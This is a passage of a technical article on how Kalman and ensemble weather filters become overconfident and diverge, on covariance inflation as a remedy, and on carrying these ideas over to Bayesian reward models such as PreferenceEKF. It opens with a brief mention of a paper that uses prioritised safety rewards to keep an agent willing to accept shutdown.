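*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) comes closer to Carey's request by giving the agent separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on a safety reward, such as the one for accepting shutdown. Deference then doesn't depend on how uncertain the agent is about the task, so an overconfident task reward can't remove it. Developers still have to specify the safety rewards correctly, but these are fewer and simpler than everything people might want from the task.

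## How a weather filter comes to ignore its observations

In engineering, a filter is a procedure that tracks a changing state by repeatedly combining a forecast with noisy observations. When a forecaster's uncertainty estimate is too small, observations correct the forecast too little. In the worst case, the forecast drifts away from the real weather while the reported uncertainty stays small, a failure called filter divergence.

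### The Kalman update

Rudolf Kalman published the best-known filter in 1960. In the simplest case it tracks a single number, such as the temperature in a town, and needs two variances. P is the expected squared error of the forecast, and R is that of the thermometer. The gain, which is the fraction of the gap between reading and forecast that the filter corrects, is

K = P / (P + R),

and the variance of the corrected estimate is

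(1 − K) · P.

Suppose the forecast is 10 degrees with a variance of 4, and a thermometer with an error variance of 1 reads 13. The gain is 0.8, so the estimate moves to 12.4 and its variance falls to 0.8. If the forecaster wrongly sets the forecast variance P to 0.25, the gain is only 0.2. The estimate then moves to 10.6 with a reported variance of 0.2, but its real expected squared error is 2.6.

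The filter next forecasts the state at the time of the following observation, a step that Petrie (2008), in *Localization in the ensemble Kalman Filter*, sets out in full. For a single number, if the forecast model multiplies any existing error by m,

next P = m² · (variance of the corrected estimate) + Q,

where Q is the variance of the new errors that the model itself adds. Forecasters generally don't know Q, and Petrie notes that they either set it to zero or estimate it.

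None of these variances depends on what the thermometer reads. The filter in the example would report a variance of 0.8 whether the thermometer read 13 degrees or 30. The Bayesian linear head of a reward model has the same weakness.

### A truth that moves when the filter assumes it stands still

Setting Q to zero when the model makes errors can be enough to cause divergence. The textbook *Optimal Filtering* (Anderson and Moore, 1979) illustrates this with a truth that moves by a random step of variance 1 between observations, which also have an error variance of 1. The filter assumes the truth stands still, so it uses m = 1 and Q = 0, and it starts with a variance of 1. After n observations, its reported variance and its latest gain are both 1/(n + 1).

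| Observations so far | Gain | Reported standard deviation | Real typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 5.7 |
| 399 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 11.5 |

The filter's estimate is a plain average of the starting guess and every observation so far. After 99 observations, about half the numbers in that average are at least 50 steps out of date. The latest observation has a typical error of 1, so after only three observations a forecaster would do better to use the latest one instead of the filter's estimate.

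A filter with the correct Q of 1 settles within a few observations. Its forecast variance then satisfies P = P/(P + 1) + 1, which gives P = 1.618, a gain of 0.618 and a typical error of 0.79.

By the hundredth observation, the first filter's forecasts typically miss the reading by 5.9, while its variances imply a miss of about 1.0. This discrepancy is plenty of evidence that the filter has failed, but the update doesn't use it. In Anderson and Moore's terms, old data "saturate" the filter, which may then have "learned the wrong state". Steady drift causes a similar error. If the true value rises by 0.1 between observations, the filter lags about 5 behind after 99 observations.

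With m = 1 and Q = 0, the Kalman filter is Bayesian updating about one fixed number. Its variance shrinks as 1/n, as the variance of a reward posterior does. If developers add 100 comparisons to a posterior that rests on 9,900 similar ones, the new comparisons get about 1% of the total weight, even if people's preferences have since changed.

Assuming too much noise does much less harm than assuming too little. Anderson and Moore present a result, associated with Heffes and Nishimura, about filters with wrong noise levels. If a filter's model is otherwise correct and it assumes at least as much noise as there really is in the state, the observations and the starting estimate, its reported variance is never smaller than the real one. If the filter in the example assumes steps of variance 4 instead of 1, it reports a typical error of 0.91. Its real typical error is 0.86, only slightly worse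 than the correct filter's 0.79.

In their textbook, Anderson and Moore associate divergence with little or no assumed noise in the state, constant biases, and systems in which disturbances don't die out by themselves. They add that divergence seems to come more from errors in the model than from errors in the computation.

### From one variance to an ensemble

Kalman's filter required too much computation for weather forecasting. A global model had about ten million variables when Petrie wrote, so P, the table of their variances and covariances, would have had a hundred trillion entries. Kalman's equations also assume a linear model, but the atmosphere is nonlinear.

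In 1994 Geir Evensen introduced the ensemble Kalman filter, which avoids both problems by running each member of an ensemble through the full forecast model and estimating P from the variance across the members. It also calculates how errors in different places vary together, so a reading in one town can correct the forecast for a neighboring town.

The early versions corrected every member with the same reading. Burgers, van Leeuwen and Evensen (1998), in *Analysis Scheme in the Ensemble Kalman Filter*, showed that this makes the spread too small. For example, five members that forecast 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 degrees have a variance of 2.5. A thermometer with the same error variance reads 13. Because the two variances are equal, the gain is 0.5 and the corrected variance should be 1.25. But moving each member halfway to 13 gives 10.5, 11, 11.5, 12 and 12.5, which have a variance of 0.625.

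Moving every member towards the same reading multiplies its distance from the mean by 1 − K, and so multiplies the variance by (1 − K)². This leaves out K²R, the uncertainty that comes from the thermometer's own error. Burgers and colleagues restored it by adding a separate random error to the reading for each member. In the example, K²R is 0.625, which brings the variance back to 1.25 on average.

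They also explained why nobody had noticed the fault. One of Evensen's tests used very accurate observations, with an error variance of 0.02 against a forecast variance of 1. The corrected variance should have been 0.0196 but was 0.00038, which is far too small. The difference is less than 2% of the forecast variance, however, so it could be mistaken for statistical noise. Atmospheric observations are less accurate relative to the forecasts, so the fault matters more for them.

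### Why small ensembles still report too little

Even when the filter treats the readings correctly, a small ensemble tends to underestimate the variance after an update. Suppose the real forecast variance and the readings' error variance R are both 1, so the corrected variance should be 0.5. By chance, one small ensemble has a variance of 1.5 and another has 0.5. Their average is correct, but the update reduces them to 0.60 and 0.33, which average only 0.47. This happens because an ensemble that is too wide has a large gain, which removes most of the excess, while one that is too narrow has a small gain and stays too narrow.

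*Ensemble Data Assimilation without Perturbed Observations* (Whitaker and Hamill, 2002) measured this bias by repeating the update a million times with random ensembles of five. The corrected variance averaged about 0.44 instead of 0.5, and it was too low 59% of the time. Adding random errors to the readings left the average unchanged but made individual estimates less accurate, and 62% of them were too low. With these errors, an ensemble needed 13 members to estimate the variance as accurately as five members did without them.

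Whitaker and Hamill therefore proposed a filter that needs no random errors. It corrects the ensemble's mean with the usual gain and the members' distances from the mean with a smaller one. In the thermometer example, those distances shrink to 71% of their former size instead of 50%, which gives exactly the correct variance of 1.25. The filter does not remove the bias caused by small ensembles.

Houtekamer and Mitchell had described a related problem in 1998, which they called inbreeding, where the same members determine the correction and then receive it. They proposed running two ensembles and using each to calculate the gain for the other, so that an ensemble that is too wide by chance doesn't also get too large a gain as a result. *Ensemble Kalman filter theoretical formulation and practical implementation* records the dispute with van Leeuwen that followed. Van Leeuwen predicted that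 the variance of the paired ensembles would be larger than ideal. Whitaker and Hamill found that it was in the five-member example, but that it was also very close to the real squared error.

A direct calculation shows why both findings are right. If the forecast's error variance is 1, as stated, a gain estimated from five members produces a real squared error of 0.56 on average, because the gain is usually somewhat too large or too small. The average error estimated from paired ensembles is also 0.56, but from a single ensemble it is 0.44. Small size therefore raises the real error above 0.5, and the members' double role lowers the estimated error. Pairing requires twice as many members, though, and Whitaker and Hamill found that it did not reduce the extra noise from randomly altered readings.

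### How one cycle's false confidence reaches the next

Each forecast starts from the corrected ensemble, so any missing spread carries over. Pasmans describes a loop in which a forecast that starts with too little spread loses more in the next correction, and this repeats until no spread is left and observations no longer have any effect.

In *Adaptive covariance inflation in the ensemble Kalman filter by Gaussian scale mixtures*, Raanes, Bocquet and Carrassi (2019) dispute the last step, calling it a misconception that the bias of small ensembles makes the spread collapse to zero. As the spread falls, the gain falls too, and a smaller gain removes less spread.

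In one example from Raanes and colleagues, the forecast's error variance doubles between observations, the observation error variance R is 2, and a correct filter reports a variance of 1 after every correction. Suppose each correction leaves the variance 11% too low, about as much as with Whitaker and Hamill's five members. The reported variance then settles at 0.78 while the real squared error is 1.04, so the filter is overconfident but does not diverge. Raanes and colleagues also ran 40 members through a nonlinear model with the same exact solution, and the reported variance averaged 0.98 even though sampling errors kept arising.

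According to Raanes and colleagues, a filter in a linear system diverges only if there is an error from outside the filter, such as the missing Q in the drifting-truth example. That filter's real error grows because the truth keeps moving, but its reported variance falls because nothing adds to it. If a forecaster corrects Q after 99 observations, the next forecast has a variance of 1.01 and the gain rises from 0.01 to 0.50. Four observations later, the typical error has fallen from 5.7 to 0.8.

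In chaotic systems like the atmosphere, a narrow ensemble may also widen too little during the forecast, and the shortfall tends to be larger the narrower the ensemble starts. Overconfidence in one cycle can then worsen overconfidence in the next, even with a perfect model. Raanes and colleagues present this as a heuristic explanation, without a proof. An ensemble with too few members to represent all the growing errors will also diverge.

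Model error is probably the larger problem in practice. Houtekamer and Mitchell, in *Practical ensemble data assimilation*, found that it dominated how errors developed in their system. Forecasters usually compensate by deliberately increasing the ensemble's spread. Some users of these filters outside meteorology do the same, as *Data assimilation for estimating time-varying reproduction numbers* describes for epidemics.

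The loop applies only in part to reward models. When developers retrain a reward ensemble from scratch on all their comparisons, the old ensemble's spread doesn't carry over, so it cannot shrink from cycle to cycle. If they instead update a posterior batch by batch, its width does carry over, and with a fixed reward, nothing widens it again. Active learning can add a loop in either case, because too small a spread keeps the algorithm from selecting the comparisons that would expose the error.

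### Estimates that run to infinity

Ordinary divergence is easy to miss because the forecasts still look like plausible weather. In catastrophic filter divergence, the estimates grow until they exceed the largest number the computer can represent, even though the true state stays bounded. *Data assimilation* (Kelly, 2015) gives an example using Lorenz-96, a simple weather model with 40 variables arranged in a ring. The filter in this example receives observations of every fifth variable.

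Gottwald and Majda (2013), in *A mechanism for catastrophic filter divergence in data assimilation*, studied a version with five variables and gave the filter observations of only one. They used six ensemble members and very accurate observations. In one run, the filter tracked the truth closely until about time 55. It then lost track of the truth, and its estimates wandered with a typical error of about 18, as in ordinary divergence. At about time 62, the estimates blew up numerically.

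The cause is how the filter corrects variables it can't observe. It multiplies the difference between the observation and the forecast of the observed variable by C/(P + R), where C is the covariance between the errors of the two variables. A small ensemble can make P much too small and C much too large. With invented values of 0.04 for P, 0.4 for C and 0.01 for R, the multiplier is 8, so a difference of 0.5 moves the unobserved variable by 4. If R were 1, the same difference would move it by only 0.2. The larger correction may produce a state that the real system would never reach. The forecast model then pulls it back towards realistic states so fast that the numerical calculation can become unstable.

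Accurate observations therefore contribute to these blow-ups, whereas ordinary divergence gets worse when observations are noisy. Gottwald and Majda found that blow-ups needed observation errors that were small but not zero, and that an ensemble of 400 members prevented them. Each cycle had the same chance of a blow-up, however long the filter had been running, and in one setting the average wait was 3,324 cycles.

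Smaller time steps in the forecast model made blow-ups rarer, but the numerical method is not the only cause. In *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation*, Tong, Majda and Kelly (2015) cite a proof for a simple model that the filter's own corrections play a crucial part. *Nonlinear stability and ergodicity of ensemble based Kalman filters* (2015) reports that ensembles behave stably when observations cover every variable but can diverge in either way when observations are sparse. In the experiments of *Controlling overestimation of error covariance in ensemble Kalman filters with sparse observations* (2011), blow-ups stopped once observations were more than about two days apart, probably because the ensemble had time to regain its spread.

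## Covariance inflation: how forecasters widen an ensemble

Forecasters who know that their ensemble is too narrow widen it with covariance inflation. In every cycle they enlarge the ensemble's variances and covariances, which raises the gain and lets observations correct the forecast more. Whitaker and Hamill report in *Evaluating methods for representing model error using ensemble data assimilation* that by 2011 every ensemble Kalman filter in weather prediction used inflation or some other method to make up for missing sources of error. Forecasters can multiply the spread, add to it, or restore part of what the last correction removed. They can choose the amount by trial and error or estimate it from the observations.

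### Multiplying the spread

Anderson and Anderson (1999), in *A Monte Carlo Implementation of the Nonlinear Filtering Problem*, multiplied the forecast covariance by a factor λ greater than 1. For the members x_i of an ensemble with mean x̄, this amounts to

x_i ← x̄ + √λ · (x_i − x̄).

Inflation multiplies each member's distance from the ensemble mean by √λ, which leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies all variances and covariances by λ. With λ = 1.21, members at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 degrees move to 7.8, 8.9, 10, 11.1 and 12.2, and their variance rises from 2.5 to 3.0. The forecaster then makes the usual correction with the larger gain λP/(λP + R).

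The common remedy for divergence at the time was to add random noise to the forecast. Anderson and Anderson preferred to multiply the ensemble's spread, because the widened ensemble then tends to stay close to states that the forecast model could reach on its own. *More on Dealing with Error; Inflation*, a set of tutorial slides (Anderson, 2005), adds that multiplying can preserve linear balances between variables. It also shows that if the plausible states lie along a curve, stretching the ensemble in a straight line moves members off the curve, and the forecast model may blow up.

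The filter in the drifting-truth example diverged because it assumed a still truth, although the random steps had a variance of 1, as did the observation errors. Suppose the forecaster now multiplies its forecast variance by λ in every cycle. The variance settles where each correction removes exactly what the inflation added, so λ(1 − K) = 1, and the gain is

K = 1 − 1/λ.

With λ = 2.618, the gain is 0.618, the forecast variance is 1.618 and the corrected variance is 0.618. These are the values of the filter with the correct Q. The inflated filter still has a false model of the truth, but it makes the same corrections as a filter with the right one. Other factors do worse:

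| Factor λ | Gain | Reported typical error | Real typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 7.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 2.618 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

In this example, too large a factor does limited harm, because at worst the filter discards its forecast and uses the latest reading, which has a typical error of 1. If the factor is too small, the error can grow past 1 without limit. At λ = 1.5 the filter is only as accurate as the latest reading, but it reports an error of 0.58.

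Inflation can also keep a filter from becoming too certain about a quantity that doesn't change. *Enhancing Exploration in Ensemble Kalman Inversion via Covariance Inflation and Projected Dropout* (Che, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that estimate the fixed parameters of a computationally demanding simulation by applying the same data repeatedly. Each pass counts the data again, so the ensemble's spread shrinks towards zero and progress slows. Che and colleagues pick a number Δ between 0 and 1, multiply the ensemble's variance by 1/(1 − Δ) before each pass, and treat the noise in the data as having 1/Δ times its real variance, R. With Δ = 0.1, the ensemble's variance grows by 11% before each pass, and the filter treats the noise variance as ten times its real value. If the data measure a single number directly, the gain settles at 0.1 and the corrected variance at 0.1 × 10R =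 R, which is the variance the data justify when counted once. Che and colleagues prove that for linear problems the expected misfit then falls exponentially to its minimum. Without inflation, the error of the mean falls only as one over the square root of the number of passes.

### Too little and too much in chaotic models

Anderson and Anderson chose their factor by trial and error, which they considered the only workable method in general. One of their tests used Edward Lorenz's 1963 chaotic model, which has three variables. They used 40 ensemble members and observed every variable once every 50 time steps, with an error of 2.0. This version of their filter treated each member as a small bell curve whose covariance was a fraction α of the ensemble's, which adds roughly that fraction to the forecast variance. With α below about 0.1, the filter could diverge completely from the true state,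 leaving an error as large as the difference between two randomly chosen states of the model. The error was lowest at an α of about 0.15 and rose at higher values because the filter made less use of its forecast.

The best inflation factor depends strongly on how good the forecast model is. In *Dynamical effects of inflation in ensemble-based data assimilation*, Scheffler, Carrassi and colleagues (2021) ran a 32-member ensemble of the Lorenz-96 weather model, observing every variable at every time step with an error of 0.05. When the forecast model was perfect, a λ of about 1.01 was enough, and larger values only increased the error. They then added small random errors to the simulated truth but not to the forecast model. The filter now needed a factor of at least 1.025 to avoid divergence, so 1.01 would have failed. Its error was lowest near 1.21, far more inflation than it needed to avoid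 divergence.

### One factor for the whole globe

A factor that is right in one place can be wrong in another with different observations. In the drifting-truth example, the factor of 2.618 is correct only when the thermometer's error variance is 1. The correct factor would be 11.9 for an error variance of 0.1, and 1.64 for an error variance of 4. The random steps add a variance of 1 in every case, but an accurate reading leaves the filter with little variance to multiply, so a larger factor is needed to add the same amount.

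With the poor thermometer and a factor of 2.618, the reported forecast variance settles at 6.5 instead of the correct 2.6. With no thermometer, it keeps growing. Over ten cycles the real variance grows by 10, but the inflated variance grows about 15,000-fold. Anderson warns in a set of slides that variables without observations can "blow up" like this, for instance near the top of a global model. Whitaker and Hamill report a milder effect from an earlier comparison, where uniform inflation gave too much spread wherever observations constrained the forecast less.

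Their remedy is to tie the inflation to what the observations have just done. Let σ_b be the spread of the ensemble at some grid point before the correction and σ_a the spread after it. Relaxation to prior spread replaces σ_a with

(1 − α)·σ_a + α·σ_b,

where the forecaster chooses α between 0 and 1. To achieve this, the forecaster multiplies each member's distance from the corrected mean by 1 + α(σ_b − σ_a)/σ_a. Suppose the forecast spread is 2 in two towns. An accurate thermometer, with an error variance of 1, cuts it to 0.89 in one town, and a poor one, with an error variance of 36, cuts it to 1.90 in the other. With α = 0.5, the relaxed spreads are 1.45 and 1.95. The first town gets 62% more spread, the second gets 3% more, and a town without a thermometer gets none.

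An older variant, which Zhang, Snyder and Sun proposed in 2004, relaxes the members themselves. Write x′_b for a member's distance from the mean before the correction and x′_a for its distance afterwards. The new distance is

(1 − α)·x′_a + α·x′_b.

At α = 1, the correction moves the ensemble's mean but does not change how the members are arranged around it. Over many cycles, the members line up along the few errors that grow fastest, so the ensemble represents fewer and fewer of the possible errors.

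Whitaker and Hamill compared these methods in a simplified two-level model of the global atmosphere. They simulated the true atmosphere at a finer resolution than the forecast model used, so the forecast model was imperfect. Every 12 hours, they updated a 20-member ensemble with observations from 1,022 places, which were the locations of real weather balloons in the Northern Hemisphere and their mirror images in the Southern. Relaxing the spread gave the lowest errors of the three and was the least sensitive to the choice of α. Relaxing the members came next, but its errors became very large once α exceeded the best value. A single factor for the whole globe did worst. Each ensemble was still slightly too narrow at the setting that minimised its error, so the setting that gives the best forecasts doesn't necessarily give a spread that matches the forecast error.

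Both kinds of relaxation depend on a forecast model that makes the members drift apart, as a model of the atmosphere does. When α is below 1, the relaxed spread is smaller than the forecast spread, so the ensemble shrinks in every cycle if the forecast step adds no spread. In the drifting-truth example, where the filter's model adds none, relaxation with α = 0.9 makes the reported variance fall about ten times more slowly, but it still falls to zero.

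### Adding noise

Additive inflation gives each member its own random error:

x_i ← x_i + q_i,

where the forecaster draws each q_i from a distribution with mean zero and covariance Q. On average this raises the forecast covariance from P to P + Q. The right amount doesn't depend on the instruments. In the drifting-truth example, a Q of 1 is correct for every thermometer, and for no thermometer at all.

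Additive inflation also repairs a collapsed ensemble faster than multiplicative inflation does. In the drifting-truth example, correcting Q after 99 observations brought the typical error down to 0.8 within four more. If the forecaster starts multiplying the variance by 2.618 instead, the error is still 3.5 after four observations and takes eight to reach 0.8, because a variance near zero stays small when multiplied by 2.618. An ensemble with no spread would never recover through multiplication.

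Realistic errors to add are hard to find. Whitaker and Hamill ran many 12-hour forecasts with their coarse model and built a library of the errors, measured against the finer run. In every cycle they drew 20 errors at random, subtracted their mean, scaled them and added one to each member. Real forecasters can't build such a library because they have no perfect record of the truth. But Whitaker and Hamill got nearly as good results with 12-hour changes in the coarse model's own weather, which require no knowledge of the truth. The lowest error was 8.8 metres per second with these changes and 8.6 with the library of forecast errors.

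Additive noise alone gave lower errors than any multiplicative method alone, and combining it with relaxation of the spread worked best. Whitaker and Hamill then removed one source of error at a time. Relaxation alone worked best when the forecast model was perfect, and noise alone worked best when the model was imperfect but the ensemble had 200 members instead of 20. This is good evidence that relaxation compensates for the sampling error of a small ensemble and noise compensates for errors in the forecast model. A more physical method, which fed random energy back into the model's winds, was not significantly better than the simple noise.

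Scheffler and colleagues found the reverse ranking in their experiments. Multiplication gave an error of 0.0163 and additive noise gave 0.0177, even though the noise came from the same distribution as the real model errors, apart from a scaling the researchers had tuned. A method that calculates most of the added covariance instead of drawing it at random gave 0.0151. The researchers attribute part of the difference to chance variation in the random draws, which matters in an ensemble of 32. Within a single cycle, noise can also introduce errors in directions the ensemble did not contain, which multiplication cannot do.

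### Estimating the factor from the misses

Trial and error is expensive in a large model, because each trial means running the whole system for weeks of simulated weather. Adaptive inflation estimates the factor while the filter runs. If the forecast's real error variance is λP and the observation's is R, the squared gap d² between forecast and observation should average λP + R. Rearranging gives

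λ = (average of d² − R) / P.

The diverged filter's hundredth forecast typically misses the reading by 5.9, so d² averages about 34.8. With P = 0.01 and R = 1, the formula gives an inflation factor of about 3,400. This raises the filter's gain from 0.01 to 0.97, so a single observation brings its estimate back close to the truth.

A single gap between forecast and observation is a poor guide to how much inflation is needed. In an example in Anderson's slides, the two are 4.714 expected standard deviations apart, which could be model error or chance. Widening the forecast reduces the figure to 3.698 because it increases the expected standard deviation. Gaps can also be small by chance. In the drifting-truth example, a filter with the correct Q needs no inflation, but the formula would give it a negative factor after 46% of single observations, because d² is often smaller than R. Forecasters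 therefore have to pool many gaps, across places or over time.

Jeffrey Anderson did this in 2007 by treating the inflation factor, λ, as one more unknown for a filter to track. As Raanes and colleagues describe it, the forecaster starts with a bell curve for λ and assumes that λ stays the same from one cycle to the next. When an observation arrives, the forecaster uses Bayes' rule to reweight each value of λ by how probable it made the gap between the forecast and the observation. The most probable value solves a cubic equation, and a new bell curve around it becomes the starting point for the next observation.

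*Spatially and temporally varying adaptive covariance inflation for ensemble filters* (Anderson, 2009) gives every variable at every location its own inflation factor. An observation also changes the factors of other variables, by an amount that depends on how strongly they correlate with the observed one. Whitaker and Hamill note that in a global model with conventional observations, this method inflates most over North America and Europe, where observations are dense. The pattern closely resembles the one that relaxation to prior spread implies. In Whitaker and Hamill's two-level model, Anderson's method was about as accurate as the best-tuned relaxation and needed very little tuning.

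A bell curve gives some probability to negative variances, which are impossible. Forecasters usually deal with this by setting a lower limit on the factor, which can bias the estimates upwards. El Gharamti's 2018 version avoids the problem by using a distribution that covers only positive values.

### Treating the covariance itself as uncertain

The ordinary ensemble filter calculates a covariance from a few dozen members and treats it as exact. Marc Bocquet's 2011 finite-size filter drops this assumption. It averages over every mean and covariance that could have produced the members, weighting each by how well it fits them.

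Raanes and colleagues show that this average reduces to a simple one, in which the forecast is a mixture of bell curves. The curves all share the ensemble's mean, but each has the ensemble's covariance multiplied by a different factor α. The factors cluster around 1, more tightly when the ensemble has more members. The mixture has thicker tails than any single bell curve, so it gives more probability to the truth being far from the mean.

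A mixture is awkward to update, so the filter picks one factor after it has received the observations. For a single observation, in a model with at least as many variables as the ensemble has members, the factor is the α that minimises

(N − 1/N)/α + (N + 1)·log α + d²/(R + αP),

where N is the number of members. The first two terms keep α near 1, and the third favours a larger α when the gap d is large. Take 20 members with P = R = 1, so that the expected gap is 1.4. A gap of that size gives a factor of 0.97, which is practically no change. A gap of 5, or 3.5 times the expected size, gives 1.34, and a gap of 7.1 gives 2.0. With 100 members, the gap of 7.1 gives only 1.13, because the covariance from 100 members is far more reliable and the filter needs much stronger evidence to depart from it.

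The finite-size filter needs no tuning when the forecast model is perfect, and it adds negligible computation. But it accounts only for the error that comes from using a small sample. It starts with an inflation factor near 1 in every cycle and carries nothing over from earlier cycles, so it can't detect that the forecast model is persistently wrong.

### How much the choice of scheme matters

Raanes and colleagues therefore combined the two ideas in a hybrid that multiplies the covariance by two factors. It estimates a slowly changing factor for model error from past gaps, and adds a finite-size factor that can jump from one cycle to the next. They compared the hybrid with Anderson's 2007 method and with a simpler one that keeps a running average of estimated factors, giving each new estimate a weight of one in 1,001.

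In their main experiments, the researchers simulated the true system with a version of the Lorenz model that has 36 slow variables and 360 fast ones. The forecast model contained only the slow variables, plus a linear correction for the missing fast ones. The researchers tuned each adaptive method for one setting, then changed how strongly the system was driven or how much faster the fast variables were. As a benchmark, they tried 40 fixed inflation factors for each setting and kept the best.

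Without further tuning, the adaptive methods came close to the best fixed factor. In all but fairly extreme settings, they were more accurate than a fixed factor 0.1 above the best. The hybrid was slightly better than the other two almost everywhere, but in a test with the three-variable model its advantage disappeared when the ensemble had more than three members. Raanes and colleagues suggest that the main purpose of inflation is to prevent divergence, which a scheme either does or doesn't do. They conclude that more elaborate ways to estimate a single factor are unlikely to bring significant improvements. In a strongly driven system, the finite-size filter could also inflate so much in one cycle that the forecast model blew up, a failure that the averages don't show.

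In the more recent *Auto-differentiable data assimilation*, Adrian, Sanz-Alonso and Willett (2026) use machine learning to fit the inflation factor together with the forecast model's parameters. They run the filter over a series of observations and track how each parameter affects the estimates. Then they calculate a loss from the discrepancy between estimates and observations, adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeat until the parameters stop changing. This requires only noisy and incomplete observations, not the true states. The method saves the forecaster many trial runs, but it still produces one fixed factor, which doesn't adapt when the observing network or the model's errors change later.

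### Errors that inflation cannot remove

Inflation widens an ensemble without changing its mean. If the forecast model has a bias, an error always in the same direction, a wider ensemble helps only because observations then correct more of the bias. Suppose the forecast model in the drifting-truth example also adds one degree of false warming in every cycle. With λ = 2.618, the corrected estimate is too warm by 0.62 degrees on average, and its typical error rises from 0.79 to 1.00. The best factor is now about 4.5, which reduces the error to 0.88. Subtracting the extra degree from each forecast would bring the error back to 0.79. Anderson likewise notes in the slides that inflation can lessen the damage of a bias, but that a forecaster who knew the bias would correct it directly.

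Raanes and colleagues tested this with a forecast model whose constant driving force was wrong. All the adaptive methods had similar errors, generally well above the spread of their ensembles, which they attribute to the bias. In their main experiments, they first removed the linear part of the bias because inflation is poorly suited to systematic errors.

A bias in the observations is even harder to handle. If every thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, the filter's estimates will be 2 degrees too high on average, whatever the gain. The forecasts then agree with the readings on average, and the gaps between them are no larger than with accurate thermometers. Adaptive inflation, which relies on those gaps, would leave the ensemble as it is.

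## Widening a reward posterior

Covariance inflation carries over most directly to a reward model that is itself a filter. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents one called PreferenceEKF. It uses an extended Kalman filter, which replaces curved relationships with straight lines near the current estimate. PreferenceEKF treats the parameters of a neural reward model as the state and each comparison as an observation. It assumes that the state stays constant apart from a little random noise of variance U. U corresponds to Q in a weather filter, and V, the assumed variance of the labels, corresponds to R.

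### A Kalman filter that learns a reward

As in weather forecasting, the full table of covariances would be too large. Zhou and Biyik therefore train the network briefly on eight comparisons, saving 200 snapshots of its parameters. They use the snapshots to calculate 200 directions that capture how the parameters changed, and the filter adjusts the network only along those directions. Random directions worked about as well when there were enough of them.

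A version with one parameter shows how the update works. Let θ be the reward gap between two options and P its variance. The predicted probability that a person picks the first option is p = σ(θ), and the label y is 1 if the person does so and 0 otherwise. A small change in θ changes p by h = p(1 − p) times as much. For each label the filter calculates, in this order,

P ← P + U,

K = P·h / (h²·P + V),

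θ ← θ + K·(y − p),

P ← (1 − K·h)·P.

Zhou and Biyik set U to 0.0001, and both V and the starting variance to 0.07. If θ starts at 0 and the person picks the first option, the gain K is 0.24, θ rises to 0.12, and the variance falls from 0.0701 to 0.0660.

The main tests covered 12 simulated control tasks, such as running, steering through mazes and twirling a pen with a robot hand. Each method received 60 further labels generated from a known reward. Over the course of learning, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences significantly better than an ensemble of five networks, dropout and a common Bayesian approximation. It did about as well as a sampling method, but took 12 minutes where the sampling method took 780.

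The filter's uncertainty was less useful for choosing which comparisons to ask about. The filter learned only slightly faster with the comparisons it expected to be most informative than with random ones, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The ensemble clearly benefited from choosing its comparisons. With labels from a crowd of real annotators, no method fitted the preferences well, and none gained from choosing its comparisons. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had several distinct kinds of preference, which a single bell curve can't represent.

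On one task, with three random seeds, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and the second-lowest Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes), but neither measure tests the spread of the rewards.

### What the two noise settings do

V determines how much each label counts. The real variance of a label is p(1 − p), or 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, so a V of 0.07 gives such a label 3.6 times the weight it has under the Bradley-Terry formula. The published equations double this overstatement by comparing both p and 1 − p with the label, as if they were independent measurements. A V of 0.07 would be right for a pair on which about 92% of answers agree. Many of the simulated pairs were probably that lopsided, since only 5% to 15% of the labels were mistakes. But active learning tends to select pairs whose outcome the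 model can't yet predict, and the filter overstates the evidence most for those.

These tests were too short for U to add much variance. Over 60 labels it adds 0.006 to the variance of each parameter, less than a tenth of the starting value. It would matter more in a longer run, because without U the weight of the latest label keeps falling as 1/n, as in the filter that treated the true value as fixed. With U at 0.0001, and each label weighted as the Bradley-Terry formula implies, the weight in the one-parameter version settles at about 0.5%. The filter then never becomes more certain than it would be after about 200 labels without U.

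Zhou and Biyik added the noise to prevent overfitting. Much larger values of U stopped the model from learning at all, and very small ones caused numerical errors. Performance was sensitive to all the noise settings, which they tuned by trial and error, as Anderson and Anderson did with their inflation factor.

### Tempering as a form of inflation

Most Bayesian reward models update on a fixed dataset and have no forecast step. Developers can widen such a posterior by tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power a below one:

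posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^a.

Each comparison's loss then counts a times as much. If the prior is negligible, the curvature of the total loss falls from nH to anH, and the variance rises from 1/(nH) to 1/(anH). Tempering with a power of 0.1 therefore gives the same posterior as multiplying the final variance by 10, and neither moves the centre. In a Kalman filter, dividing V by a has the same effect as tempering. By this measure, PreferenceEKF gives an evenly matched pair a power of at least 3.6, which narrows the posterior instead of widening it.

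The prior matters most where there are few data. In the Bayesian linear head with 99 comparisons between answers of different length, the uncertainty was 0.1 for length and 1 for politeness, which no comparison had tested. Tempering with a power of 0.1 raises the uncertainty for length to 0.30 and leaves politeness at 1, its prior value. Multiplying the whole covariance by 10 raises them to 0.32 and 3.2. Tempering is therefore safer in a model with thousands of embedding dimensions, because it never makes the posterior wider than the prior. Likewise, in Grünwald and van Ommen's formula for linear regression, the power multiplies only the information from the data.

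### Why a fixed factor fails and a floor works

In the example with two groups of annotators, the fitted gap between the tactful and the blunt answer is 0.307 and the average gap is 0.4. The posterior needs a standard deviation of 0.046 to put 0.4 within two standard deviations of its centre. With 10,000 independent labels, its standard deviation is 0.020, so the variance has to grow by a factor of about 5. With a million labels, the factor is about 530. No fixed power or factor is right for both cases, because extra labels narrow the posterior without reducing the error.

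Inflation at every label behaves differently from a single inflation at the end. If developers multiply the variance by λ before each label, the information from all earlier labels shrinks by the same factor. The total settles at

λ / (λ − 1)

labels' worth, which is 101 for λ = 1.01. The number of labels that developers collect beyond the first few hundred no longer affects the width. Parameter noise has a similar effect. If each label carries information H and the noise has variance U, the posterior variance settles at about √(U/H).

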